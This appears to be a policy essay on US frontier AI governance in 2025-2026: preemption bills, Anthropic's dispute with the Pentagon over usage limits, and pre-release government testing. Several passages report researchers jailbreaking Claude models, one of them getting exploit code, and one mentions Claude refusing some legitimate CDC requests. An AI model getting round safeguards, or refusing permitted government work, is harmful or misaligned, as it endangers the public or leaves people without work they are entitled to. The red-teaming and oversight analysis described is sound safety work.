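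### Preemption with nothing in return

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill set no federal safety standard to replace them. Supporters in the Senate rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans later tried to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill but dropped that attempt too, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

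On 11 December 2025 Trump turned to an executive order, in which he told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws, for instance by arguing that the laws interfere with interstate commerce. He also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.

A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the lawsuits would have to succeed, and they may not. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument against a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms are in other states.

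SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order and is still in force. The order may have had more influence on laws that states were still negotiating, such as New York's RAISE Act.

In March 2026 the White House told Congress what it wanted in a federal law. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would override state laws on developing AI. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

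### Obernolte and Trahan's first draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a more serious bargain in a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though states could still have regulated how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large developers would also have needed outside safety audits twice a year.

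Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws, which was a fair description because the draft followed them closely. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the federal version. But the draft would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content.

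Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said in a statement that the draft turned the states' minimum requirements into a federal maximum. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. LawAI, a legal think tank, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but thought Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

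Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that the draft appeared four days after a dozen congressional aides returned from a trip to Austin, Texas. The aides, who included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI, spent three days on tours, dinners and briefings with companies such as Google, Nvidia and Dell. An arm of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group that lobbies for preemption, sponsored the trip. ITI praised the draft when it came out.

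The 269-page draft could not have been written in four days, so the trip can't explain it. The trip is better evidence of how companies gain influence without asking for a particular clause, since aides heard at length why state laws are a problem for the industry.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety part of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill has three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

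| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for an annual audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier that can see the company's records at any time |

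The spending test would catch a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which the state laws' revenue thresholds could miss.

A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. In California each company decides how specific its framework is, so the change would take an important power away from them. The official could, for example, require measurable danger thresholds and tighten them later without going back to Congress.

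The verifiers would judge whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as the point where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. This is the weakest part of the bill, because a developer can promise enormous benefits from almost any frontier model, and there is no agreed way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of thousands of deaths. The company would also choose its own verifier.

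Bova and colleagues proposed much the same arrangement in their model of a regulatory market, but their private regulators lose money if they miss an unsafe company. The FRONTIER Act would instead rely on licensing, a ban on material misrepresentations and an annual report on the verifiers' independence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would write the report.

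A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with new evidence. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost the company $10 million a day.

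None of the three state laws grants such a power, and the bill also improves on them in smaller ways. It makes a loss of control over a model a reportable incident even if no one is hurt, so it would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Penalties for ordinary violations could reach $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. A company that released a model without a required safeguard and took a month to fix the problem could owe up to about $30 million under the federal bill.

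In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. The June draft's ban would have ended after three years, but the summary of the July bill includes no expiry date.

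ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the bill's preemption of state laws and its lack of a channel for whistleblowers. The second objection is serious because, even with auditors on site, employees are the people most likely to know that a company has hidden a problem.

I think the July bill would have given the country stronger rules on the day it passed than the three state laws did. The risk was that a commerce secretary who disliked regulation could later set weak minimum requirements and never issue an emergency order, and states could do nothing to make up for it.

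### The Senate talks

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) tried to write their own version in the summer of 2026, but they published no text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the bill based on aides and a lobbyist. According to that account, the bill would have given developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government block some unsafe models, allowed companies to challenge those decisions in court, and overridden state AI laws.

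A duty of care would have brought back part of what Newsom vetoed in SB 1047. The senators disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, also raised concerns in public.

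On 16 September, more than a dozen organisations sent the Senate a letter, published by ARI (2026), asking that the government set the safety standards, that audits be compulsory and independent, and that states keep the right to go further. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. The same day, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

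The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that the committee would not act before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Opponents blocked a separate bill by Senators Mark Warner and Brian Schatz the same day.

### One rule or fifty

The best argument for a single national rule is that a frontier model is the same product everywhere. A developer can't sensibly train one model for Illinois and another for Texas, so the strictest state sets the rule for people who can't vote there. The White House makes this point when it calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon". Federal agencies also have the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon, and no state has anything comparable.

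Companies' complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker. Shaw counts more than 100 AI bills that became law in 38 states in 2025, but they cover matters such as deepfakes, privacy and automated hiring. Obernolte and Trahan's bills would leave states free to regulate most uses of AI, and the three frontier laws the bills would override already nearly match each other.

The case for the states begins with their record. They passed laws while Congress didn't, and they have corrected each other's omissions, as when Illinois restored the audits that California had dropped. A bad state law is also easier to fix than a bad federal one. If a president is friendly with the companies and chooses not to enforce a federal law, an independent state attorney general can still bring a case. (The FRONTIER Act would keep part of this protection by letting state attorneys general enforce its penalties.)

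But the states have been less bold than this argument implies. No state has yet passed a requirement to hold back dangerous models. California's governor vetoed one, and New York's governor negotiated one away. Preemption would mostly take away the states' chance to pass such a requirement after a worse incident.

A federal floor would give companies less certainty than a ceiling, since one state could still impose a badly designed duty on the whole industry. It would also give the public the benefit of the federal powers without relying entirely on one agency. If Congress insists on a ceiling, it could reduce the risk by letting the agency raise the standard and by making the preemption expire after a few years. The June draft had the expiry date, and the July bill has an agency with rulemaking power.

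### What the companies want

By autumn 2026, all the large developers were asking for some kind of regulation. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found "a variety of proposals without clear rules".

**OpenAI** wants one federal standard based on the three state laws, and wants to bar states from adding to it. The company already has to prepare for those laws, so a matching federal standard would require little extra work and would protect it from stricter state rules. Its support for compulsory annual audits fits its interests less well, because an auditor might have ruled against it in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The same is true of its request in August for California to toughen SB 53, although the federal standard it wants would stop California from doing that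 again.

Anthropic has publicly asked for compulsory testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. In June it told Congress not to block state laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). These positions go against its immediate interest, since the government could block Anthropic's own models and the company would have to keep complying with several states' laws.

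Anthropic's private proposals were friendlier to developers. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the evaluation's result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

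Hashim (2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* and found the draft much weaker. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the Commerce Department could not set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also override the three state frontier laws and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

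The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first and defend the order in court afterwards, while Anthropic's draft requires the department to win in court first, and the model may still be in use during that time. The delay matters a great deal if the danger really is imminent. But requiring a court ruling first also protects a company from a president who uses safety as a pretext. Anthropic had clashed with the Trump administration that year and had reason to want such protection.

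Anthropic said that the draft reflected proposals it had promoted since June. It could also argue that the draft met its own condition for preemption, since none of the three state laws provides a way to stop a model. That would be a generous reading of "rigorous," because a stronger bill had been before the House for three months. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

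**Google** has proposed an industry-backed body, under federal supervision, to verify safety audits. In September it was planning one with OpenAI and Anthropic called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The plan was modeled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves its rules.

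The new body would be weaker than FINRA unless Congress gave it similar powers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, but a developer could ignore a group formed by three rival companies. With those powers, the body's rules would bind Google too, and it could hire people who understand the models at salaries the government can't match. Its founders would still have a lot of influence over the rules for their competitors. Hadas Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised Trump against the idea. Wheeler argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that developers need outside pressure to put the public interest first.

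Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have defended open-weight models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs them, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. Microsoft's interest is more mixed, because it also has a large stake in OpenAI, whose main products compete with open models. Any power to withdraw a model threatens Meta, because an emergency order would do little about copies already in circulation, so legislators who worry about catastrophe would want stricter tests before an open release.

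Their argument has merit regardless of who profits from it. Researchers can study an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and a small company can build on one without depending on a larger rival. An open model that can help make a biological weapon is still dangerous, but these benefits are good reasons to regulate models by what they can do instead of how companies release them.

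### After the midterms

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so they will decide which bills reach a vote. The election result affected the preemption debate within weeks, when Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act to let states keep stronger laws. She published a summary on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

On the same day, Beyer, California Democrat Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, bring in outside reviewers, set civil penalties and give the government emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,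 2026). Maloy wants room for Utah to set its own safeguards, which shows that some Republicans also object to preemption.

| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft, October | SAFE AI Act outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can update the standards | Commerce Department | Congress only | Still to be written, but meant to adapt as AI changes |
| Who checks | Auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Registered evaluators without a licence | Outside reviewers |
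| Who can stop a model | Commerce secretary, with court review afterwards | A federal court, at the department's request | The government, in an emergency |
| State frontier laws | Overridden | Overridden | Kept, and states may go further |

Some proposals would leave the companies with even less control. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in Washington in November, would have federal agencies and national laboratories define levels of hazard and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government already does for nuclear sites and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. Developers would no longer each decide what level of danger is unacceptable, as they do under both the Seoul commitments and the state laws.

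The industry has not given up on uniformity. In December ITI (2026) proposed a single federal approach to frontier AI for the new Congress.

Democrats can now block preemption, but they need Republican support to pass any federal law, because Trump can veto a bill and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Many Republicans will want preemption in return.

The election left companies that want one national rule needing a deal more than the rule's opponents do. If Congress passes nothing, the state laws stay in force, and other states can copy or strengthen them. Democrats should therefore be able to ask for more than the July bill offered. But a long delay would be bad for Democrats too, because none of those state laws lets an official stop a dangerous model.

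## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a dispute over limits on use

The bills in Congress would let officials hold back a model that its developer wants to release, but in early 2026 the Pentagon objected to limits set by a developer. Anthropic would not let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person making the decision. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, and by the autumn it had won in one court and lost in another.

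### What the contract allowed

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, drawing on both sides' emails and sworn statements. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for the military's version were looser than the commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

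These two limits were only written terms. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not change or switch off a model once the military had it. The Pentagon didn't treat the limits as a security problem at first. While both were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with it in July 2025.

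That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic set the limit on autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. For example, an official who may lawfully look up one person's public records could use a model to do the same for millions of people. Anthropic also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

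### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

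Amodei refused on 26 February. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the demand. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

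Trump announced the government-wide ban in a social media post the next afternoon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating the contract, emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

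The notice was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei interpreted it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. But more than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures took effect, far more than the July 2025 agreement, which was worth at most about $100 million a year.

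### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It described limits much like Anthropic's, ruling out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but it also accepted use for all lawful purposes. The contract wording it published ruled out directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy already required human control, so the Pentagon could loosen that limit by changing its policy. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording against surveillance of Americans.

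OpenAI also said it would keep its own technical safeguards around the models. In a memo to Anthropic's staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just taken over one of Anthropic's customers, so the remark is weak evidence about how well the safeguards work. OpenAI's approach could even be stronger in one respect, because a company that runs its own safeguards may notice forbidden use. Anthropic had stricter wording but no way to see whether the military kept to it.

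The other developers' terms are less clear. Hegseth's remark about other vendors suggests that they accepted his wording without resistance, but he made the remark while trying to pressure Anthropic.

### Who should decide

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change what the military may lawfully do, but nobody elected Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, said a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but it can't embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

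The Pentagon had some evidence for this worry. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in a December meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to wait for a vendor's approval during an attack. Officials also cited the commercial version of Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but the refusals showed that a developer's choices can get in the way of legitimate government work.

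The argument is weaker against a written limit that both sides know in advance. The Pentagon had worked under these limits for two years and could hire another company if it no longer liked them. Thayer, who makes a version of the argument, concedes that a company may turn the work down. The democratic argument therefore gives the Pentagon a good reason to end the contract, but it doesn't justify punishing Anthropic for refusing.

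Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer may refuse uses it thinks its product is unsafe for. This is most convincing for autonomous weapons, because the developer knows a good deal about how its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that the proposed limits came from this knowledge and weren't "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Military testers could check a claim that the model is unsafe, and the claim might stop being true as models improve.

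The limit on surveillance depends more on a political judgement that the law permits too much of it. Anthropic may well be right, but an AI company has no special authority on how much privacy Americans should have. Congress is the proper body to settle that. Until it does, allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to officials who want the capability, under laws that may not have anticipated it.

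### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. It filed one in Lin's court in California and the other, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

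The Pentagon first told Lin that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. It dropped this claim after Anthropic showed that it had no access to the deployed models. The Pentagon then argued that the company might slip something harmful into a future version, but the military and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

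In his four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic also had no chance to respond before the designation. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it himself while negotiating the contract.

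The D.C. Circuit was far more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex.

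| Measure | Whom it affects | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to stop using Claude | All federal agencies | Lin: unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic | All military contractors, even for unrelated work | Lin: no law permits it |
| First designation | Suppliers of national security systems | Lin: unlawful |
| Second designation, under the 2018 law | The Pentagon's information systems, including contractors' work on them | D.C. Circuit: lawful |

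The evidence for Lin's account of the motive is strong. Officials kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic, which they would hardly have done if they had really feared sabotage by the company. In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower measure and gave much more weight to Hegseth's judgement of what was risky.

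On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

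The Pentagon can meanwhile keep Claude out of its systems, though Lin's ruling bars the wider bans. Even this narrow exclusion may lead contractors to drop Claude from their civilian work. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers, suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that uses Claude for both military and civilian work might find that simpler than keeping the two apart.

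CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling broadens what can count as a supply-chain risk. It also backed Anthropic in court, together with TechNet and ITI. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief for Anthropic, in their personal capacities. AFPI says it filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit.

### A customer with a government's powers

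The Pentagon was a customer in this dispute, not a safety regulator. It wanted fewer restrictions, and it didn't set a standard for frontier models or ask whether Claude was safe for the public. (The export-control directive that Anthropic received in June 2026 is a separate matter.) A customer who dislikes a seller's terms can buy elsewhere, and Lin confirmed that the Pentagon could too. But an ordinary customer can't declare the seller a security risk or tell thousands of other companies to stop dealing with it.

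Anthropic wrote the two limits, but only the Pentagon could check its own compliance. If officials had used Claude to watch Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a whistleblower or a newspaper, and could then have complained of a breach of contract. But this weakness helped Anthropic in Lin's court. If a company could monitor the military's use and cut it off, its limits would work much better as safety measures, but the company would also look more like the threat Michael described.

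No regulator would have stepped in either. The state laws on frontier models deal with catastrophic risks and don't forbid surveillance by a customer, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Anthropic could enforce its limits effectively only by refusing to sell. That kept Claude out of uses Anthropic objected to, but the Pentagon had another supplier the same day. Only Congress, or all the leading developers acting together, could limit what the military does with AI.

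Still, Anthropic kept a costly promise that no law required, which is evidence against the prediction that competition weakens such promises. By contrast, it dropped its promise to pause in a policy published on 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth. A pause could have lost the company its place among the leading developers, whereas refusing two uses put one customer at risk, at least until Hegseth threatened the rest of its business.

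That threat may matter more to other developers than to Anthropic, which went ahead with its share sale in November while the case was unresolved. A smaller company that depends on military contracts could not take the same risk. Unless the full D.C. Circuit overturns the September ruling, such a company has good reason to accept "all lawful uses" without argument.

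## Government testing of models before release in the United States

The Pentagon had objected that Anthropic's limits on Claude were too strict, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreigners access to its two newest models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them altogether. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. Two years earlier, federal testers had depended on developers to give them access voluntarily.

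### The agreements of 2024

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, as the federal testing centre was then called. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, so its staff could test them and suggest improvements together with AISI in London. The companies did not have to adopt the suggestions.

When the testers found a problem, the company decided what to do about it. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes reported on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released a month earlier. They had got past its built-in safeguards in most cases by using jailbreaks that were already public. In 2025 the American testers found two flaws that could have let an attacker take over the computer that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within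 one business day.

Voluntary testing works well when the company wants a flaw fixed as much as the government does. The agreements offered much less protection against a flaw that would force a company to delay a launch.

### The order of 2 June

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 imposed no reporting duty like the one in Biden's revoked order, but it asked for more, since it invited developers to hand over the models themselves. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

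1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which ones are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

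The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait much longer. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. The order also doesn't specify what happens if the government decides a model is dangerous.

An earlier draft from May had allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Companies may also have influenced the order by example, in what looks like another case of the template effect. Anthropic had released an earlier Mythos model only to selected partners in April, and the order made that kind of staged release part of federal policy.

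Under section 3(c), nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this clause limits only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, ten days later.

### The directive to Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws.

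At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to the court filing *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that later sued for the government's records. According to the filing, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, had never before used the authority behind the directive to control access to a model.

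Under American export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

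Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look minor, but it named the models it compared so others could check the claim, whereas the government's letter apparently contained nothing to check.

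The government had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, along with AISI and several private groups. Anthropic says that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Taking part in this testing did not keep the company from losing its product three days after launch.

In the government's defence, a jailbreak found after release is new information, and officials who believe a model can help attackers shouldn't wait months to act. Export control was also too imprecise a tool for this purpose. No law let officials briefly suspend a risky model while they examined the evidence.

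Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Four days later Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote to the company that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July. For 18 days, the government had required a licence before any foreigner could use either model, even though the president had just ruled out licences for new models.

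Anthropic says the testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre and the bureau that issued the directive are both part of the Commerce Department. If that account is accurate, one part of the department considered the safeguards strong after another had found them inadequate.

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic announced four commitments to the government: expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a shared voluntary standard for the industry. Some of these continued earlier work, and there is no evidence that officials demanded them in exchange for lifting the controls. Still, Anthropic had just lost its best product for 19 days, which gave it a strong reason to offer them.

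Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. The government currently has no such scale, so a common one would be useful, but if officials adopt this one, they will be using a test written by the companies to decide when the government should step in.

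### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

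Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 partners and that OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, had told employees the government was approving access one customer at a time.

OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. The company wrote that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI agreed to the request because it saw this as the best way to reach a wide release within weeks.

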